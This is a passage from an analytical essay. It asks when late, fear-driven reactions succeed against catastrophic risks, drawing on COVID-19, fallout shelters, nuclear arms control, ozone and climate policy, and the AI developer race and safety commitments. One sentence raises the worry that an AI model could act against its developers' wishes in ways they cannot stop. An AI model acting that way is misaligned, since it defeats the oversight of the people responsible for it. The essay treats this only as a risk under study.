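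But unfamiliarity did not prevent a reaction in 2020. Few Europeans had lived through anything comparable, and none had lived under a national lockdown against a disease, but pictures of crowded Italian hospitals were enough to convince them of the danger. People may therefore need to recognise a threat, but not to have experienced it before, in order to react. A computer program whose goals had become dangerous may be harder to recognise as a threat because it would be harder to photograph.

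Martin imagines a slow version of such a danger, in which the warning signs grow over a couple of years, small disasters occur and officials reassure the public. Then attitudes suddenly change and governments restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late. One of his readers doubted that such restrictions would hold for more than a few years, because researchers could keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers.

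A strong reaction can also be badly designed. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), when the first lockdown began, none of the UK's four governments had a plan for ending it. They gave little thought to a second wave and did not examine closely enough how closing schools would affect children. A government that reacts late may have to choose between a crude measure and none, because it has no time to develop a better one.

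One reply is that experts can prepare measures in advance, even if nobody is listening yet. *Hinges and crises* (2022), an essay on the lessons of COVID-19 for long-term risks, points out that the pandemic suddenly made policies such as closed borders and payments to much of the population acceptable. Advisers who have contacts in government and a proposal already "in the drawer" can then shape what the government does in a panic. This seems right, but someone has to pay for the proposal to be written while the subject is unfashionable, and a written plan can't replace a factory or a trained workforce.

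In 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, inside and outside government (*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, 2021). Several thought governments would improve their defences only after a disaster. In late 2019, one adviser recalled how the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed American security policy, and feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only when it was too late. That prediction was good, but 16 people found largely through personal contacts cannot represent all policymakers.

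### Preparation after COVID-19

*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* is much more pessimistic about the same events. It argues that governments spent trillions while the virus was killing people, then failed to provide the much smaller sums needed to prepare for the next pandemic. The essay compares what three programmes were supposed to receive with what they had received by the time of writing.

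| Programme | Planned or promised | Received |
|---|---|---|
| The European Union's health emergency authority, 2022–2027 | €4.5 billion | €3.3 billion |
| American pandemic preparedness plan of 2022 | $88.2 billion | About $0.77 billion |
| The international Pandemic Fund | $3 billion | $3.1 billion |

The yearly European amounts in the essay add up to €3.6 billion, not €3.3 billion. As readers pointed out, only the American programme clearly fits the account of collapse, and even there Congress never approved the money. The Pandemic Fund received what donors had pledged, although it says it needs another $1 billion, and the European programme had about two years left to run. Many politicians may never have cared much about preparation, rather than having forgotten about it.

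The American figure of $0.77 billion is still dismal. It is less than 1% of what the White House thought necessary, although it does not include everything the United States spends on preparing for pandemics. The essay values the health that Americans lost to the pandemic at about $5 trillion. If a similar disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $50 billion a year. A programme that cost $10 billion a year would be worthwhile if it prevented only a fifth of that loss.

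Money is also an incomplete measure of learning. Scientists can now make new vaccines faster, several countries have held official inquiries, and governments have adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement. *Global Health Governance and the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a research review, concludes that the Agreement strengthens coordination and financing but lacks enforceable accountability. But some people learned to distrust vaccines or their governments, which could weaken the next reaction.

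The gloomy reading is compatible with Martin's, since he never expected much planning and his theory predicts that interest will fade with the danger. But if even a pandemic that killed millions produces so little preparation, the next late reaction will begin from nearly as weak a position as the last. The gloomier essay similarly argues about AI that anyone who expects a small disaster to make people take the danger seriously should explain why the pandemic mostly didn't.

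Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) have tried to learn from the pandemic more systematically. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024) sets out their research agenda. They want to identify the decisions that changed the course of the pandemic, what would have happened if people had decided differently, and which lessons apply to dangers such as extreme climate change and new technologies. This approach could separate bad luck from bad decisions, although nobody can test what would have happened otherwise.

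CSER's *Lessons from COVID-19* also points out that natural pandemics are arguably among the global catastrophic risks for which the world is best prepared. Even so, governments often left open the gaps that official exercises had exposed, despite years of warnings from experts. This should worry optimists, because governments facing a newer danger may have no equivalent of epidemiologists, health agencies and a century of records.

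### Conditions for a useful late reaction

*Hinges and crises* suggests that lessons from COVID-19 apply best to a crisis that unfolds over weeks or years, is at least partly visible, gives governments a role and involves the general public. Schubert's list and the objection about self-protection suggest a slightly different set of five conditions. None is strictly necessary, but each makes a strong late reaction more likely to come in time and to work.

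Fear alone will achieve less when the people who need to act gain little protection for themselves. In March 2020, a healthy pensioner who avoided a crowded shop lowered her own risk of dying, but an infected worker who isolated got no such benefit.

**Visible feedback.** People in Ireland adjusted their behaviour to published case numbers, which let them see within days or weeks that the danger was growing. HIV gave no such signal at first because people can carry it for years without feeling ill. It had spread widely before doctors described AIDS in 1981 and anyone could react to it.

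A late reaction can limit a catastrophe only if enough time remains, after people become frightened, for them to agree on a measure and for it to work. Britain locked down two months after the closure of Wuhan, having wasted much of that time, and could still bring infections down. If each infection had led to eight others, two months would have been far too long to wait.

Staying at home to avoid COVID-19 required no new technology, so people could begin the day they became afraid. It would have helped much less against Zika, because the mosquitoes that carry it often live in and around people's homes. COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and test, so they could not have been ready by April 2020, however afraid people were.

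A strong late reaction is more likely to limit a catastrophe when there are few enough actors to police. Governments could close schools and airports much more easily than they could check who was visiting whom in millions of homes. The smallpox virus is even easier to control because only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold it, and international inspectors can visit both. Having few actors matters most when they gain nothing personally by acting, because frightened people protecting themselves need little policing.

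## The record for nuclear war, the ozone layer and climate change

If the conditions for a useful late reaction are roughly correct, they should help explain what happened with the older dangers of nuclear war, ozone loss and climate change. The questions for each are what individuals could do, whether they did it, what moved governments to act, and whether states then kept their promises to each other.

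### Fallout shelters

In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy told Americans on television that they should be ready to protect their families from a nuclear attack. A home shelter was usually a reinforced corner of the basement or a buried box in the garden. It could not withstand a nearby explosion, but it could shield people from fallout, the radioactive dust that settles over a wide area afterwards.

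Very few American households had a fallout shelter. American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* puts the number at about 1,500 nationwide when Kennedy took office in January 1961. Bishop, in *The Struggle to Sell Survival*, cites an estimate of 200,000 shelter kits sold in 1961 and 1962, or about one for every 270 households. He warns that the figure is uncertain, partly because some owners kept their shelters secret. Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters* reports that 1.4% of Americans had a shelter in 1962, but this comes from a survey of eight cities.

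Many more people looked at shelters than bought them. In Michigan, more than 2,000 people looked round one dealer's $725 model over eight weeks, but he sold only one shelter. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when nuclear war seemed closer than ever, another dealer took his model round car parks and shopping centres and cut the price by $100, but nobody bought it.

More families took cheap precautions than expensive ones. According to Time's *Civil Defense*, a Gallup poll found that about one family in five had done something to prepare. Nine million families had stored food, while three million had altered their homes, some only by reinforcing the basement.

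A shelter protects the family that builds it, so free-riding cannot explain why so few people built one. A survey of 3,514 people in December 1961 suggests a better explanation. Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues (1963), in *The Fallout Protection Booklet*, report that 70% expected bombs to fall on their own town if war came. Only 36% thought they could do anything in advance to protect themselves from fallout if that happened. For people living beyond the reach of the blast, 76% thought a shelter would give at least some chance of escaping radiation sickness. But only a third thought a major war was likely.

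Among people with an opinion on each question, only 4% held all the beliefs that would make a shelter seem worth buying soon: that war was likely, that it would come within two years and that they could protect themselves from fallout. The sample came from telephone directories in eight cities and does not represent the country, but the result suggests that fear leads people to take precautions only when they think the danger is near and the precautions will work. Most people had good reason to believe both about COVID-19 in March 2020.

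Price mattered too. A $725 shelter kit cost more than a typical family earned in six weeks, and Gizmodo reports that 75% of those surveyed would have accepted a free shelter. Buyers also had to carry several cubic yards of sand into the basement, and people who rented a flat had nowhere to put a shelter.

National surveys in the early 1960s found that at least half of Americans preferred community shelters to private ones. Kennedy's government shifted towards community shelters at the end of 1961, but by then the Berlin crisis had eased. His $450 million programme waited in two congressional committees without a hearing, and Time quotes his explanation: "When the skies are clear, no one is interested." Between 1951 and 1953, Congress had provided only about 10% of the civil defence money that President Truman requested, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout*.

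Switzerland instead passed a law in 1963 that required shelters in new buildings, and it now has shelter places for roughly its whole population. Swiss families did not have to decide for themselves whether war was likely, and most paid for their place as a small part of the price of a building. It is not known whether the shelters would have saved many lives, because no one has attacked Switzerland with nuclear weapons.

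### The nuclear freeze

Citizens could also press their governments to make war less likely. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, a proposal that became known as the freeze. In June 1982 perhaps a million people marched for disarmament in New York, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a statewide vote on it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting the freeze.

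Neither superpower froze its arsenal. President Reagan opposed a freeze, and in 1984 he won 49 states against a candidate who supported one. Yet in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at around 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen to an estimated 12,187 by January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

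Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that they pushed Reagan into negotiating, and he quotes officials who feared that the freeze would reduce support in Congress for new weapons. The timing of Reagan's offers is consistent with this. He first offered to give up medium-range missiles in November 1981, weeks after huge demonstrations in western Europe, and he proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, as the American campaign was growing.

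The case against crediting the freeze campaign is that Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, as Paul Lettow shows in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005). NATO also began deploying its new missiles in Europe in late 1983 despite the protests. Agreement came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the campaign had faded.

Some of Reagan's advisers liked the 1981 offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it. Gorbachev eventually accepted it, and it became the basis of the 1987 treaty. The protesters may therefore have helped to bring about a proposal that mattered only when a different Soviet leader came to power. Even if they did, the movement was far from getting what it asked for.

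The nuclear freeze campaign is at least good evidence that many people will put political pressure on a government even when no individual's effort makes much difference. However, taking part required little effort, since marching took an afternoon and voting took less time than that.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

For much of the period after 1987, the United States and Russia kept their main arms control promises. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and inspected each other's bases. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and both met those limits on time.

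The inspections were easier to disrupt than the limits. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but they stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). Each government then had to rely mostly on its own intelligence. The 1987 treaty had already collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a banned missile.

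New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without limits on their arsenals for the first time in decades (Sobhan, *New START*, 2026). President Putin had offered to keep respecting the main limits while they negotiated a replacement. President Trump declined, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties. Trump considered New START a bad deal that was being "grossly violated", Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reported.

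Trump's government wants China to join any new nuclear arms agreement, while China points out that its arsenal is much smaller. American planners do not want to accept a limit with Russia while China builds freely, and Chinese planners see little to gain from a limit that would keep them behind. Trump has said that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

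The wider arms control system has done no better. UN News (2026) reported that in May 2026 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended a four-week conference in New York without an agreed declaration. It was their third such failure in a row. The conference's president had warned beforehand that the treaty might lose its credibility if they failed again, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

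On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes.

More modest cooperation has lasted better. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) points out that the United States and Russia still use Cold War arrangements to avoid starting a war by mistake. They warn each other before certain missile launches and run permanent communication centres, which the United States used on 11 September 2001 to assure Moscow that its alert was not aimed at Russia. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it gave notice of missile tests over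 the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Unlike cutting an arsenal, giving warning of a test immediately protects a state from a mistaken response, so the state has a reason to do it even if it trusts nobody.

Nuclear weapons do not fit well with the hope that small groups cooperate more easily. Nine governments own all of them, and two own about 86%. Having so few owners makes an agreement easier to check, but it does not give any government a reason to sign one.

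### Spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were likely to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. The danger was serious but would develop over decades.

Shoppers could respond to the ozone warning immediately by buying roll-on deodorant instead of a spray, and many did. Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The recession of 1974–75 may explain part of the fall, but companies clearly believed that customers cared. In 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax promised to stop using CFCs and advertised the fact. The US government banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978.

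The shoppers who gave up CFC aerosols acted for the common good, or because their friends did, since one person's hairspray has no detectable effect on her own risk of cancer. Switching cost them almost nothing, because pump sprays worked about as well and the hydrocarbon gases that replaced CFCs in aerosols were cheaper. People who will give up a few pence for the ozone layer may still refuse a sacrifice as large as a week's wages.

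Shoppers' influence was also limited. They could see the aerosol can in the bathroom, but few knew which gas was in the refrigerator or had been used to make the foam in the sofa. The use of CFCs in refrigerators and foam kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

### The Montreal Protocol

A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and governments, unlike shoppers, could regulate them directly. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. The industry had resisted regulation, and it slowed its work on substitutes after 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. A substitute that costs more than a CFC has no market until everyone has to stop using CFCs. In 1986 DuPont said it could supply alternatives within about five years if regulation created the demand, and it then supported international limits.

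The United States also had a strong selfish reason to act. Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold games with Dannenberg, gives the American government's estimates in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts CFCs alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All treaty members cut CFCs | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

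Most of the benefit came from cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the totals depend heavily on how one values lives far in the future. But the benefit of acting alone was 65 times the cost, which leaves a lot of room for error. On these figures, the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if every other country had done nothing. MacAskill made the same argument about extinction risks.

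In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. When countries agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nobody had proved that CFCs were the cause, but the "ozone hole" made a slow chemical process look like an emergency. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when they required those countries to stop almost all production by 1996.

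The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged free-riding. Without them, a country could have stayed out, attracted the factories that members were closing and sold CFCs back to the members. The Protocol banned members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling CFCs to them. It also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each country that joined shrank the market open to non-members, so staying out meant losing more trade. A government that would join only if enough others did could therefore expect them to join.

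Poorer countries had used very few CFCs and saw no reason to pay for a problem they had not caused. They received ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, money from a special fund to convert their factories. China and India joined soon after richer countries agreed to provide the money. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Protocol, and production of the substances it controls has fallen by about 99%. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

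States did not always comply with the Montreal Protocol. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, and foreign donors paid it to close its last CFC plants by the end of 2000. Smugglers sold illegal CFCs in America and Europe throughout the 1990s.

A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped other scientists trace roughly half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China. Investigators from an environmental group had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper. China increased its inspections and prosecutions. By 2019 annual world emissions had fallen by about 18,000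 tonnes, to roughly their level before the increase.

The episode is encouraging because nobody can hide a large release of CFC-11 from instruments that sample the air. But scientists took about six years to notice the release and publish their findings, and the offenders were small, obscure firms. Enforcing the treaty still depended on China policing its own factories. China had little to gain by protecting those firms, and doing so could have seriously damaged its reputation.

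### What households can do about the climate

Climate change resembles ozone loss, but far more human activity contributes to it. Nearly everything people do uses energy, and coal, oil and gas still supply most of that energy.

In the spring of 2020, much of the world stopped flying, commuting and visiting shops, which accidentally tested how far personal restraint can reduce emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions for the year fell by only about 5%, as power stations, steelworks and heating systems kept running. Emissions recovered almost completely in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had calculated in 2019 that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cuts of 7.6% every year for a decade.

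Household choices still matter, particularly when they last. Someone who replaces a gas boiler with a heat pump decides once, while someone avoiding crowds has to decide every day. Early buyers of solar panels also helped manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply, which benefited buyers in countries that had spent nothing. But commuters cannot switch to the train where there is no service, and tenants cannot choose their boiler.

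States, like individuals, have only a weak incentive to cut carbon emissions. The American government estimated in 2023 that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. If a country suffers a tenth of that damage, preventing a tonne is worth $19 to it, so a selfish government would reject a measure that costs $50 a tonne, even though the world would gain $190. A single citizen's share of the benefit is a tiny fraction of a cent. For the United States, acting alone on CFCs was worth 65 times the cost, but a large country acting alone on carbon can cut emissions only so far before further measures cost it more than they save it.

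### What people say they would pay

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Our World in Data reports that 69% said yes, but on average people thought only 43% of their compatriots would. A majority was willing in 114 of the countries. Yet in 110, most people believed the willing were a minority, according to Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*.

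Underestimating other people's willingness to act matters if people are more willing when they think others are. Those whose estimate was one percentage point higher were about 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing themselves. If the belief causes the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise the willing share by about 12 points, from 69% to 81%. That causal link is far from certain, because people who care about the climate may simply assume that others do too.

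A less hopeful reading is that people may discount their neighbours' good intentions because saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying. If only 43% would actually pay, respondents were wrong about how many of their neighbours say yes but right about how many would pay. In an American study that used the same question, people who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity, so the answers are related to behaviour. But we cannot infer from them how many people would accept a permanent deduction from their wages.

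In the poorest fifth of countries, 78% of respondents said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, compared with 62% in the richest fifth. People in poor and hot countries have more to fear from warming, but 1% of their income also pays for far smaller emissions cuts.

### Carbon taxes

A real carbon charge can meet more opposition than surveys suggest, as happened in France. The government introduced a carbon tax on fuel in 2014 at €7 a tonne and had raised it to €44.60 by 2018. It planned to raise taxes on diesel by a further 6.5 cents a litre in January 2019. From 17 November 2018, hundreds of thousands of people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts in protest. Within three weeks the government had cancelled the increase, and the carbon tax stayed at its 2018 level for years.

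The planned rise would have cost a driver who used 1,500 litres a year about €100, well under 1% of a typical French household's income. But it came on top of earlier increases, and the protesters objected to who had to pay as much as to the amount. The rise fell hardest on people in the countryside who had no alternative to driving, and the government had just abolished most of its wealth tax.

Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed French people after the protests for *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), and found that most rejected a carbon tax even if every adult received an equal share of the revenue. Respondents overestimated what they would lose and doubted that the tax would reduce pollution. In terms of Besley and Dray's model, they thought the policy was unlikely to be worthwhile and had little trust in the government proposing it.

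Canada's government returned most of the revenue from a consumer carbon charge in regular payments, but many people did not realise they were receiving them. The charge became so unpopular that a new prime minister ended it in April 2025. Sweden has had a carbon tax since 1991, which it introduced alongside cuts in income tax and which is now above €100 a tonne. Swedes' trust in their government probably helped the tax last, as did the heating networks that gave many homes an alternative to oil.

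### National pledges

States have avoided the hardest part of the problem by letting each country choose its own contribution. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every member has to submit a pledge and report on progress, but nobody can penalise a country that misses its target. The earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, so in 2011 it announced that it was leaving.

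UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that if countries kept all their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be about 15% lower than in 2019. Limiting warming to 2°C would require a cut of about 35%, and limiting it to 1.5°C would require about 55%. The report projected warming this century of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. World emissions rose by 2.3% in 2024.

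Countries' climate pledges fall short, much as pledges did in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. Projections have still improved since the Paris Agreement, when they were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming. A good part of the improvement comes from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which have made it worthwhile for some countries to cut emissions without waiting for others.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and the Agreement imposed no penalty for leaving. The nearest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules is the European Union's carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which began to apply that month. It gives other countries a reason to price carbon themselves, since they then keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. However, it covers only a few products, and several exporters regard it as disguised protectionism.

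### Four cases compared

The table scores these dangers and COVID-19 on the five conditions for a useful late reaction. The scores are judgements, and the last row gives the outcome so far.

| Condition | COVID-19 | Nuclear war | Ozone layer | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions protect those who take them | Mostly | Partly: a shelter might help | Hardly for shoppers, strongly for the United States | Hardly |
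| People can see the danger growing | Yes | Only in some crises | Yes, after 1985 | Partly |
| Enough time remains after the alarm | Barely | No, once an attack begins | Yes | Partly: delay adds lasting warming |
| The means already exist | Yes for distancing, no for vaccines | Yes | Yes for sprays, within years for other uses | Partly |
| Few actors need policing | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Outcome so far | Strong, late reaction and about 15 million excess deaths in two years | No nuclear war, but no binding limits on the largest arsenals | CFC production almost ended | Emissions still rising in 2024 |

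Ozone scores best and had the best outcome, while climate change scores worst and remains unsolved. This is weak evidence for the conditions, because whoever fills in the table already knows the outcomes and can choose how to apply each condition. For example, climate change fails the "few actors" condition if one counts drivers and households. It comes closer to meeting it, as the CFC industry did, if one counts the companies that extract fossil fuels, since 36 of them were behind about half of the carbon dioxide from those fuels in 2023.

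Four cases are also far too few to show which conditions matter. Five conditions that can each be met or not allow 32 combinations, so several different rules would fit the table equally well. For example, cheap substitutes may have been all that mattered for ozone. The conditions came partly from thinking about COVID-19, so it cannot count as an independent test of them.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is especially hard to interpret, because it may reflect good policy or luck. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% every year, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one.

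A handful of cases can refute a rule that claims to have no exceptions. Shoppers gave up aerosols even though doing so did not protect them individually, so compliance does not always depend on self-protection. Nor is self-protection always enough, since Americans declined to buy shelters that might have saved their families. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, yet this has not produced lasting limits, so a small number of states is not sufficient for government action. A better test of the conditions would start from a long list of dangers that people had warned about, including less dramatic ones such as leaded petrol, acid rain and antibiotic resistance, and have someone score each without knowing the outcome.

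## Advanced AI: who has to comply and what governments have done

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, or models. Researchers worry that, among other catastrophes, a model could help someone make a biological weapon or act against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Preventing either depends mainly on what these companies do before they train and release each new model.

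Giving up chatbots protects almost nobody, whereas staying at home during an epidemic protects a person and anyone she would have infected. An AI company will train its next model without one customer's subscription, and that customer will still live with the consequences. A single user can matter in cases of deliberate misuse, because one who makes a weapon with a chatbot's help could do harm that millions of careful users cannot offset. Developers therefore try to block dangerous requests instead of relying on users' restraint.

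Members of the public have more influence as customers, employees and voters. Customers can reward caution, as shoppers did when they gave up aerosols, but some want faster progress. In September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind these chatbots for allegedly agreeing to slow down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

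Employees have more power than customers because skilled researchers are hard to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and the board did so within days. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that some AI workers are geopolitical actors in their own right, because states often have reasons to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them.

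Using this power for safety is itself a collective-action problem. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation drew enormous attention, but Anthropic lost only one researcher. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that by late November many employees at both companies thought it was no longer safe to release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

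Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies a quieter form of pressure by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice only to show that they would fit in.

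### The race between developers

Suppose two firms are racing to build a very powerful AI system. The figures in this example are invented. If the winner's system is safe, the winner gains 100 and the loser gains 20 from living in a world with its rival's safe system. A disaster leaves both with nothing. A careful firm runs no risk of disaster, while a firm that rushes runs a 30% risk but always beats a careful rival. If both are careful or both rush, each has an even chance of winning.

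| What the firms do | Chance of disaster | Expected gain for A | Expected gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| A rushes, B is careful | 30% | 70 | 14 |
| A is careful, B rushes | 30% | 14 | 70 |
| Both rush | 30% | 42 | 42 |

Each firm does better by rushing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both were careful than if both rushed. The table also leaves out everyone else, who would suffer from a disaster but have no say in the race.

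The result changes if losing is less bad for the firms. If the loser gains 60 instead of 20, two careful firms expect 80 each, and a firm that rushes alone expects only 70, so each prefers to be careful as long as its rival is. But against a rival that rushes, a firm expects 42 if it is careful and 56 if it rushes, so firms that mistrust each other can still end up in a race that neither wants.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would choose. In their model, each team has a random level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will work without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses:

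safety = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The last term, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much ground as separates the most skilled possible team from the least skilled. The chances of disaster are then:

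| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend reducing enmity, for example through joint projects and shared discoveries, and in most circumstances having fewer teams.

They also found that information can increase the danger. With two teams and the highest enmity in the table, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if everyone knows how skilled each team is, because the leading team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. This finding concerns information about skill, so it doesn't count against making developers more open about safety. Inspectors could check a company's precautions without telling its rivals how capable its next model is.

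The model treats the race as a single contest with one winner, whereas real developers release a series of AI models and can learn from failures that are bad but not fatal. They can also lose customers if their AI models misbehave. Not every AI problem is a race, either. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a review by de Neufville and Baum (2021), points out that acting for the common good is sometimes also in an actor's own interest. For cases where it is not, the review covers government regulation, private markets and self-organising communities as possible solutions.

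### How far developers have kept their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these into 30 yes-or-no tests and looks for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI passed 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, the last to sign, passed 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test on sharing information with the government.

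A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and describing security measures in detail can weaken them. High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many passed automatically because they made no systems that produce either. All 16 passed the test on reporting what their models can do, which also serves to advertise them.

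Wang and colleagues also cannot say how much the pledges changed what companies did, because companies might have done many of the same things without them. Still, the pattern resembles the response to CFCs, when people readily made changes that required little sacrifice. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so a company that did nothing risked little more than embarrassment.

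A later assessment by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, was harsher. In December 2025, the institute graded eight developers. The best overall grade was C+, and no company received higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The grades depend partly on the institute's view of what an adequate plan would contain.

### Promises that depend on rivals

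Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor.

This is similar to conditional cooperation, but Anthropic's promise depends on its own position in the race rather than on how careful its rivals are. Anthropic behaves like the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is only as safe as its lead allows. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a developer that stops when level with its rivals may let a less careful one win. But if every leading developer followed the same rule and none was far ahead, nobody would pause, however great the danger.

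The proposals of September 2026 came closer to conditional cooperation. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from within the company. The same day, Altman said that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but, according to Lau and colleagues, did not announce similar commitments.

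Antitrust law makes such promises risky because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. If one company offers to slow down provided another does too, and the other accepts, a court might treat the exchange as an illegal agreement. Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of development would need a government waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the subscribers' lawsuit relies on public statements of this kind.

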